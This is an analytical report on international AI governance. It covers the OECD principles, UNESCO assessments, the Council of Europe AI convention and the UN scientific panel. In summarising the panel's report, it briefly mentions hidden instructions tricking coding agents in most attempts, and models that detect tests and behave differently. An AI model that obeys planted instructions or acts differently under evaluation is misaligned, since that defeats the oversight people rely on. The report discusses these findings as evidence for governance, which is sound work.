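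The institutions agreed that trustworthy AI is achievable and that companies, researchers and civil society should help govern it, but they differed on how much to leave to self-regulation. The study describes their common vocabulary as "same terminology, different values", because terms such as "human-centric" stood for different commitments. That conclusion is based on interpretation rather than the counts, though the 2019 findings make it plausible. In the hand-coded part, the method description lists a UN report among the six documents, but the results table has the Council of Europe's convention in its place.

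The study claims that the EU has made a "regulatory turn", in which talk of ethics gave way to talk of compliance, risk classes and enforcement. Accountability, which had been prominent in the early texts, became less so. The sample makes this almost inevitable. Four of the EU documents are guidelines and advice from an expert group, and the other four are the EU's 2024 AI Act and guidance issued under it. A statute is bound to contain more about compliance than an ethics guideline does, even if its drafters had the same concerns. The EU did move from one kind of document to the other, but this is clear without a topic model. The relative neglect of the environment in the later EU texts is more informative, since legislators could have written duties about energy use as easily as duties about safety.

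### The OECD Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's text was the first set of AI principles that governments adopted together. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of governments then drafted the recommendation, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. This sequence fits Natorski's argument that many groups take part in international AI governance but states keep the final decision.

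There are five principles:

1. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Those who build and run AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. They should be transparent, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and can understand and challenge its results.
4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetime.
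5. The organizations and people involved should be accountable for how their systems work.

In five further recommendations, the OECD calls on governments to invest in research, build digital infrastructure, shape suitable policy, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. None of this is binding. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment that governments will "do their best" to implement.

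Jobin's search ended a month before the ministers met, so the 84 documents it found cannot include the OECD text, although Corrêa and colleagues list it among them. The main ideas in the five principles were therefore already common in 2019, and the OECD may not have influenced a later law that calls for transparency or accountability.

Forty-two governments signed up to the OECD's AI principles at the start (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019), and by the revision of May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the EU (Digital Watch, *OECD updates its AI Principles*). That is slow growth, but the text spread further through the G20. In June 2019, within six weeks of the principles' adoption, G20 leaders welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from them. Welcoming a text is about the lightest commitment a government can make, but it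 extended the OECD's language to governments that have no vote in the OECD, including those of China, India and Russia.

In the 2024 revision, governments added concerns about misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. Before the revision, the OECD reviewed five years of implementation and concluded that the principles were a significant and useful reference for national policymakers. They may well be, but the OECD was assessing its own work. The next review is due within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years, which is a slow schedule for such a fast-changing technology.

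The Global Partnership on AI was an attempt to move from principles to practical projects. It grew out of a plan for an international panel on AI that France and Canada announced in December 2018, and it launched in June 2020 with its secretariat at the OECD. Four months earlier, the OECD had started its own network of AI experts and an online observatory of AI policies. The Partnership's experts and the OECD's worked for many of the same governments, and both groups advised on how to apply the same principles.

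At a July 2024 meeting in New Delhi, the governments merged the Partnership into the OECD's work on AI. OECD members, the EU and six other countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) now belong on equal terms, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries. The merger is a small piece of evidence that states can combine overlapping bodies, which bears on the dispute over whether such bodies are wasteful or useful experiments. It was an easy case, because the OECD already hosted the Partnership and no rival power backed the Partnership.

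### The UNESCO Recommendation and its country assessments

UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. All 193 member states at the time agreed to it. The US was not among them, since it had left in 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023. The text covers many of the same topics as the OECD's, but Golpayegani's team found more in it about gender equality, the environment and AI literacy. Like the OECD's, it is voluntary, although UNESCO called self-regulation by companies "insufficient" in its introduction to the method it uses to help governments apply the text.

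UNESCO's approach differs from the OECD's mainly in its use of this method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A national team works through questions about a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. It consults officials, companies, academics and civil society, and UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations. In India the team consulted more than 600 people and organizations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

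The number of countries involved has grown steadily. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, puts it at nearly 60, and UNESCO (2025) puts it at more than 70 by November 2025. Both figures count countries where work is under way, and neither comes with a total for completed assessments. Countries with finished reports include Chile, India, El Salvador and Cambodia. Outside funders pay for much of the programme. Projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission account for 57 country assessments, assuming no country is counted twice.

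Many of the findings concern capacity more than ethics. In Kenya, 17% of the rural population had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44%. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its national income on research. Senegal's report is closer to the subject of the Recommendation because it describes unfairness in training data. Farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in the countryside or in local languages.

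It is harder to establish what governments did with the reports. In Chile, one of the better documented cases, UNESCO worked with the government for a year and intended the results to feed into an update of the national AI policy. According to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index, the report recommended, among other things, that Chile prioritize laws on data protection and cybersecurity and create a specialized body to oversee AI policy. Chile enacted both laws in 2024, but its congress had been considering the bills before the assessment began, so UNESCO can at most have added some support for them. El Salvador already had both kinds of law when Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reported on the assessment there. Better evidence of influence would be a country that had no plans for a law and passed one after UNESCO recommended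 it, but neither Chile nor El Salvador fits that description.

Citations also show where texts have spread. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined Chinese academic writing on AI ethics and found 110 works that cited some guideline. Of these, 43 cited the EU's data protection law and 40 cited the EU expert group's ethics guidelines. Only 17 cited anything from an international organization, fewer than half the 37 that cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. The EU's voluntary guidelines were cited almost as often as its law, so binding force doesn't explain the EU's lead. Officials may read different texts than scholars do.

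### Following one definition

Because everyone uses words like "transparency", influence is easier to trace through wording too specific for two drafters to have invented separately. The best candidate is the OECD's definition of an AI system. Lawmakers have to define AI before they can regulate it, and the OECD has changed its definition once, in November 2023, so the wording of a later text can show which version its drafters used.

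| Text | An AI system is a | Its objectives | Its outputs include "content" | It "infers" | What it influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | machine-based system | human-defined | No | No | real or virtual environments |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | machine-based system | human-defined | No | No | real or virtual environments |
| European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 | piece of software using listed techniques | human-defined | Yes | No | environments it interacts with |
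| EU governments' position, December 2022 | system | a given set | Yes | Yes | environments it interacts with |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | No | No | physical or virtual environments |
| OECD, November 2023 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | physical or virtual environments |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | physical or virtual environments |
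| EU AI Act, June 2024 | machine-based system | explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | physical or virtual environments |

The final AI Act and the OECD's revised definition share 30 consecutive words, which cannot be a coincidence. The Council of Europe's version of the passage differs by one word, using "may" instead of "can". The American law of 2020 has the features of the OECD's 2019 version, as expected if Congress took the wording from the OECD.

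The drafters also acknowledged the OECD's influence. EU legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that the definition should align closely with the work of international organizations, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report names the OECD's revised definition as the source. In 2019, the EU's own expert group had proposed that AI systems "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions". Tallberg and colleagues quote this wording along with the complaint that it covered both too much and too little. Legislators chose the OECD's wording instead. UNESCO's text was much more widely endorsed, but it offered no alternative because UNESCO deliberately declined to give a single definition.

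The direction of influence is less clear than the match between the final texts suggests. The table shows "content" in the Commission's proposal two and a half years before the OECD adopted it, and "infers" in the position of the EU governments eleven months before. "Explicit or implicit" and "physical" were in the European Parliament's text that June. The OECD explains that it replaced "real" with "physical" partly for "alignment with other international processes". The OECD seems to have combined phrases from EU texts into wording that the EU then adopted. Or the phrases may have started in OECD working drafts that European officials had already seen, because the EU takes part in the OECD's work and most of its larger members belong to both. Publication dates cannot show which happened, though drafts and participants' recollections might.

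The comparison shows that lawmakers reused a non-binding text in binding ones, and that governments used the OECD to agree on common wording. That is an outcome, but the comparison doesn't show how much it mattered. A definition determines which systems a law covers, but not what their makers must do. Without the OECD, the EU would still have had an AI Act, with a different definition in Article 3.

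Shared wording also doesn't guarantee that two definitions cover the same systems. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy. The EU made autonomy part of the definition itself, as something a system is designed to have. According to the preamble, this means some independence from human involvement. A court could therefore exclude a program from the EU's law that would count as AI under the OECD's text. When the OECD presented its 2024 revision, it said its definitions encourage interoperability, meaning that rules in different countries can work together. The common wording makes this easier, but the outcome will depend on courts and regulators.

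### Are principles a cover for inaction?

Critics who speak of ethics washing suspect that companies publish values vague enough to fit whatever they already do, and so give legislators a reason to wait. Jobin's team cite the legal scholar Ben Wagner, who in 2018 described ethics as an escape from regulation. They also raise a related worry that companies use principles to turn social problems into technical ones.

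The text analyses give this charge some support. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other type of organization, and they wrote much less about discrimination, the term with legal consequences, than about fairness and bias. Of the 22 guidelines that Hagendorff compared, only four raised certification for AI products, one of the few mechanisms that would let an outsider check a claim. Hagendorff concluded that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims", which *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes in its discussion of what optional guidelines can achieve. But the lack of such mechanisms doesn't prove bad faith, because a hospital association with no power to punish anyone would write the same kind of document in good faith.

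Defenders of voluntary principles reply that binding rules need a shared vocabulary, and that governments agree on one more easily when nothing is at stake. Once a voluntary text has settled what an AI system is, they don't have to reargue it in a treaty negotiation. The history of the definition supports this argument, but it gives much less support to the broader claim that principles grow into duties. Golpayegani's team trace the AI Act's approach to the EU's older health and safety rules for products, which legislators extended to cover fundamental rights. On this account, the principles supplied vocabulary and aims, and most of the enforcement mechanisms came from product law.

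The US and the EU suggest that the number of principles in circulation has little to do with whether a government legislates, though two cases cannot settle the question. In Jobin's count, the US had 20 documents and the EU, with its member states other than the UK, had 19. If principles held back legislation, both should have been among the last to legislate, but the EU proposed a comprehensive AI law two years later, while the US still has none at the federal level. Critics who say that principles hold back legislation may still be right about particular companies and bills. To show that, they would need evidence other than a count of principles, such as lobbying records in which a company offered its principles as a reason not to legislate.

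## Treaty records: the Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, one of the laws that contain the OECD's definition of AI, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first binding international agreement on how governments and companies may use AI. (WAICO's founding agreement also binds its members, but it creates an organization and sets no rules for AI systems.) The convention is the obvious place to look for evidence that principles become law, or that binding rules change more than voluntary ones. It offers little evidence so far, because only the EU has ratified it and it has not entered into force.

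### How governments negotiated it

The Council of Europe has 46 member states, 27 of them in the EU. Its work on an AI treaty began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether one was feasible. A second committee wrote the text between June 2022 and March 2024. Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the US, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel, joined the negotiations. According to a Council of Europe overview, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

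Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the choice of forum shaped how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the American advocacy group CAIDP, reports that the Assembly accepted the draft's general and abstract wording as necessary to accommodate different legal traditions. But the Assembly wanted governments to have less freedom to invoke national security, and it urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

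The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists seven groups of texts on AI that the drafters took into account. Six were soft law, including the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The seventh was the EU's AI Act.

That list supports the argument that soft law becomes binding as governments get used to its terms, but the dates support it less well. The Council of Europe began its work in the same year that the OECD adopted its principles, so it did not wait to see how they worked in practice. Growing interest in AI ethics at the time may have led to both.

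The move from voluntary principles to a binding treaty also strengthened the content less than the legal form. The OECD's principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI became a legal duty, but governments must only "seek to ensure" such notice, "as appropriate for the context". The voluntary text is now more specific on at least one point. Since 2024 the OECD's principles have called for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, while the convention requires "adequate" oversight and leaves each party to decide what that means.

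### What a party has to do

The duties fall on governments, which must then see that public bodies and, to a varying extent, companies act accordingly. These are the main ones in the treaty's text:

| Subject | What a party must do | What softens the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Have measures on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation | Each party applies them in a way that suits its own legal system |
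| Remedies | See that organizations document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, that people can learn enough to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority | Applies only as far as the party's existing international obligations require remedies |
| Risk and impact management | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and document them | Testing before first use is required only "where appropriate" |
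| Bans | Assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban | The party itself judges which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Supervision | Set up independent oversight at home and report to the other parties | The other parties can only make recommendations |

Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's benefit after a program flags her file. The treaty's articles on remedies would require her government to make sure the office keeps records about the program, she can find out enough to challenge the decision, and some authority will hear her complaint. Many countries already guarantee most of this when an official makes the decision. The treaty would help her most where the office could otherwise say that nobody knows why the program flagged her.

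Most articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose this phrase so that governments could rely on existing laws. The explanatory report also allows "administrative and non-legally binding measures", such as guidance and circulars, so a government can meet a binding duty through non-binding guidance. The drafters' stated aim was to make existing human rights effective when AI is involved, and they did not intend to create new ones.

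The convention's largest gap is national security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The explanatory report narrows this exemption by stating that the convention still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. But the treaty does not define national security, so each government will be the first to decide what counts. National defence is outside the treaty because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organization's work. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights.

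Once the treaty is in force, representatives of its members will meet periodically as a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report within two years of joining on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and companies. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably, but the treaty gives it no power to penalize anyone.

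Voting in the Conference could become contentious. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which reproduces the European Commission's case for ratifying, states that the EU will seek 27 votes, one for each of its members. The 20 states that have signed would have 20 votes in total, but they have some leverage because the parties must adopt the rules of procedure by consensus.

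### How the treaty covers private companies

Article 3 treats the public and private sectors differently. Under paragraph 1(a), every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private activity, paragraph 1(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

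The Dutch Treaty Database has three such declarations. In a single sentence, Norway commits to applying the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU makes the same choice for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and says it will do so through the AI Act and possibly other EU laws. Ukraine instead chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any. The remaining 18 signatories have not made a declaration and can wait until they ratify.

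If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, her protection under the convention depends on her country's declaration. Norway has promised that the articles on remedies will cover such cases. Ukraine has promised to address the risk of wrongful refusals, but it could do so by encouraging banks to adopt a voluntary code, because under the explanatory report voluntary measures are acceptable and new legislation is not always necessary. Neither country has ratified the convention, so neither promise is binding yet.

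The choice may matter less in Ukraine than this suggests, because Ukraine has applied to join the EU and as a member would have to apply the AI Act to its banks whatever it had declared. For a country with no prospect of joining the EU, paragraph 1(b) could leave most commercial use of AI under whatever rules it already had.

A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected parties that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulated more, but these parties are not obliged to do so, and a party could also move from the stricter option to the looser one.

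### One ratification after two years

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, 2025). In late October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. A Council of Europe notice from September 2026, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, gives the same numbers.

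| Group | Signed | Ratified | Could count towards the three member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 15 of 19 | 0 | Yes |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 0 of 27 (the EU signed for them) | 0 | In principle, but the EU acts for them |
| The EU itself | Yes | Yes | No, because it is not a member state |
| Other states that negotiated | 5 of 11 | 0 | No |

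The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and at least three have to come from Council of Europe member states. If Canada, Israel, Japan, the US and Uruguay all ratified, the total would be six, but the treaty would still not be in force because none of them is a member state.

The EU's decision to act alone makes the rule harder to satisfy. The Commission argues that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to conclude it, so the EU's 27 member states would not ratify it separately. The three member-state ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed, so the immediate candidates are the other 15, which include San Marino and the UK.

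A treaty that starts slowly can still succeed. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, but all 46 Council members and nine other states have since ratified it. States are also still signing the AI convention. It had 17 signatures on its first anniversary, including the EU's, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since. But signing commits a government to little, and in two years none of these 20 states has ratified the convention.

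Some web pages nevertheless describe the treaty as in force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, states that the convention had met the ratification threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It lists the UK, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The UK and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed individually because the EU signed on its behalf. Official documents also contain small errors. The Commission's memorandum lists Montenegro as signing on the day the treaty opened for signature, whereas the Dutch database gives a date two months later.

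### What the treaty changes in the EU

The effect of ratification can be examined only in the EU, where it looks close to zero. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before the EU signed the convention. According to the Commission's memorandum, the Act already contains the treaty's requirements, including risk assessment, transparency, record-keeping and notice that one is dealing with a machine. Under the Commission's proposed decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would carry out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so a company that complies with the Act would have nothing new to do.

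As part of the legal case for ratifying, the Commission argued that the EU could conclude the treaty alone because EU law already covered most of the same subjects. That argument would have been weaker if the convention had added much to EU law. The treaty required no new legislation, and the European Parliament consented to it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The convention did not give rise to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, more than a year before the drafting committee began work. The treaty talks could have had some influence on the Act, since the Commission took part in both, but the documented influence is that of the Act on the convention, because the Act was on the drafters' list of texts.

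Ratification might still matter later if the EU wanted to weaken the Act. Treaties that the EU has concluded rank above its ordinary legislation, so opponents could argue that an amendment breached the convention. This argument seems unlikely to block most amendments, because the convention's duties are so general that legislators could remove much of the Act and still have measures on every subject the convention covers. The EU could also amend its declaration on private companies. The treaty would be a real obstacle only to a drastic change, such as abolishing the complaints procedures.

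### What it could change elsewhere

The treaty could change behaviour more in countries without an AI law, but for most of the likely parties, EU influence could again explain any change. Of the 15 Council of Europe member states outside the EU that have signed, seven are candidates to join the EU (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine). Another three (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) belong to the European Economic Area and adopt most EU market rules. If any of these ten pass an AI law, they may be following the EU's AI Act. In the remaining five (Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland and the UK), a new law after ratification would be better evidence that the treaty had an effect.

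The UK's position suggests that ratification might change little. In the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the government would ratify and reminded it of its statement that existing laws "will be enhanced" once it did. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave no date. She replied, accurately, that the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left broad discretion over how to carry it out, including through regulation by sector. In another statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, the government proposed to rely on its existing human rights framework.

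Others doubt that the existing framework is adequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK parliament, describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused". No single body coordinates the regulators, and the committee expects some people harmed by AI to be left without redress. The convention's articles on remedies address this problem, so ratification would give critics a new legal argument. It would also require the government to explain its actions to the other parties every few years. But the government could reply that its courts and regulators already provide remedies, and the Conference could only disagree. Domestic pressure has not worked so far either. The government's deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform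 inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Switzerland could be a more informative case. It has signed the convention, it is not a candidate for EU membership, and a conference in Zurich in September 2026 discussed how it might implement and ratify the convention. If the Swiss parliament passed a law and its drafters said that particular clauses were needed to comply with the treaty, that would be the best evidence yet that the treaty had changed something. If Switzerland ratified without changing its law, the treaty would have recorded existing practice, as it has in the EU.

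### When everyone complies

Supporters of binding law point out that states usually comply with their treaties. An old objection is that states may comply because the treaties require so little, since governments prefer to ratify what they can already meet. On this argument, a treaty should be judged by its depth, the difference between what it requires and what its parties would have done without it.

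For example, suppose 20 countries join two treaties. The first requires a data protection law, which 19 of them already have and the last one then passes. The second requires independent tests of any AI system used to decide on welfare benefits. Four countries already run such tests, and eight more start. Compliance is 100% with the first treaty and 60% with the second, but only one country changed its practice under the first, compared with eight under the second. Attributing these changes to the treaties also assumes that nothing else caused them.

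The AI convention resembles the first treaty more than the second. If it enters into force, most parties will probably be able to report full compliance within two years, but those reports will be very little evidence of its effect. The evidence would be stronger if a few governments admitted in their reports that they had lacked a remedy for some kind of automated decision and had then created one.

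Treaties with weak duties can be strengthened later, and the drafters provided for this. In the preamble, they recognized the convention's "framework character" and the possibility of adding further instruments on specific issues. The Conference of the Parties can consider amendments and additions. Modest initial duties may also attract governments that would have refused strict ones, and regular meetings then let officials exchange information and press for more. The usual example is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation, and two years later in Montreal they agreed on limits for the chemicals that deplete ozone. The framework gave them somewhere to negotiate, but scientists had also reported the hole over Antarctica in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much the Vienna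 text contributed.

Other frameworks have developed slowly or stalled. States agreed in 2018 on a protocol to modernize the Council of Europe's data protection convention, 37 years after the original opened for signature. The CCW has five protocols, but states have not agreed on a sixth after twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons.

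## Case studies: the United Nations panel and dialogue

The Council of Europe's convention contains legal duties but has few signatories. In August 2025, governments at the UN instead created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI for all 193 member states, neither of which can make rules. Both are well documented in public sources, from the committee that proposed them to the first report and the first conference in July 2026. They are a good case for judging what universal membership adds, although each has completed only one round.

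### From an advisory body to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body pointed out that 118 countries belonged to none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for capacity-building and a global fund. It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being.

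A few days later, on 22 September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create the panel and the dialogue. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue says the Compact acted on the advisory body's recommendation, and Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel a "direct product" of it. But governments had been negotiating the Compact for months, so a report published that same week can hardly have given them the idea. They may have taken it from the advisory body's earlier work, or both they and the advisory body may have taken it from elsewhere, since France and Canada had proposed such a panel in 2018.

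The Compact left the details open, and governments took another eleven months to agree on them, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the disputes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. Governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

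Governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they left them out of resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Oweke's account comes from one side of the negotiations, but the resolution supports it, because it does not specify how the panel should approve its reports or settle disagreements. The attempt to keep ODET at a distance had limited success. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), ODET coordinates the secretariat, though the staff who help with drafting come from the UN University and answer to the Panel on content.

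### Who sits on the Panel, and who objected

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

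Guterres proposed the 40 names on 4 February 2026. Eight days later the US asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

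The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to an AP report in Newsday, she also said the US would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which allows the Panel to do little except write and present reports. Nobody had asked for a vote on that resolution six months earlier. The complaint about the selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General picked 40, and governments had about a week to consider his choices.

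The US could not block the appointments in the Assembly, which approved them by 117 votes to 2, and two American professors sit on the Panel. US opposition still matters more than one would expect from that vote because, according to the Panel, the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025.

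Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing his close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Oweke raises a similar worry about companies, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The resolution requires all members to disclose such interests but doesn't specify which would disqualify someone. The UK asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would fill part of the gap the negotiators left.

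### What the Panel may recommend

Governments asked the Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel summarizes existing research and runs no experiments. It can report, for example, that the safeguards in AI models fail more often in languages with little training data. That would help a minister decide whether to require tests in the local language, but the Panel is not supposed to tell the minister to require them.

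In practice, the Panel's work is hard to separate from advice. In its first report, the Panel wrote that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which is advice by any ordinary standard. It also described a UN-based platform as a promising option for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be a sensible idea, but it is awkward coming from the Panel because the UN runs its secretariat.

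The other, firmer limit is that the resolution confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The Panel therefore left out autonomous weapons and every other military use. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate insofar as that use concerns the military.

### The preliminary report

The Panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The findings fall into seven domains.

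| Domain | Main finding | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Evaluation methods and governance are not keeping pace with capabilities | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built tools bring measurable gains where local conditions support them | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, within a care network that provided follow-up |
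| Economy | Gains depend on skills, data and reorganized work, and it is unclear who will receive them | Employment of young US workers in exposed jobs fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents, which act with little supervision, help attackers and are also targets | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
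| Human rights, information and democracy | Harm comes mainly from how companies design and deploy systems, less from single outputs | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves a few languages well, and companion chatbots have spread faster than evidence of their safety | Chatbots provide therapy or companionship to at least 24% of US adults |
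| Management, governance and reliability | Governments have to decide before the evidence is complete | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few measure their real-world effect |

The Panel calls the problem in the last row an evidence dilemma. If governments act now, they may regulate the wrong thing, and if they wait for good evidence, it may be too late to intervene. The report gives several reasons why the evidence lags. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of what governments see. A model may have memorized the answers to a public test during training. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. Some models can detect a test and may then behave differently. The Panel's proposed remedies include harder tests that require a system to carry out tasks, research into what happens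 inside a model, and monitoring after release.

The report also lists seven subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Two are economic: whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and what will happen to jobs. Three more are AI's environmental impact, its supply chain, and its cumulative effects on individuals and societies. On biological and chemical weapons, the Panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise someone would need, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. The last subject is how well governance instruments work. The Panel inventoried them and concluded that evidence of their real-world effect "remains thin". Some have no measurement tools, and others are measured only by inputs, such as money spent or people trained.

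Three months is very little time for a report of this breadth, and the rush led to some inconsistencies. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the economics chapter gives this figure for the US alone and counts from 1940. The Panel writes in one chapter that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, but elsewhere limits a similar claim to pornographic deepfakes. These inconsistencies do not affect the main findings, but they suggest that the text needed outside review. The Panel plans wider consultation for later reports.

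According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's value nevertheless lies in how quickly experts from different countries reached consensus. That is a fair point, but the consensus is hard to examine. According to the disclaimer, members broadly agree but need not endorse every point, and readers can't tell which points were in dispute. Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports attach standard terms such as "high confidence" to their findings, but the AI Panel has no equivalent yet.

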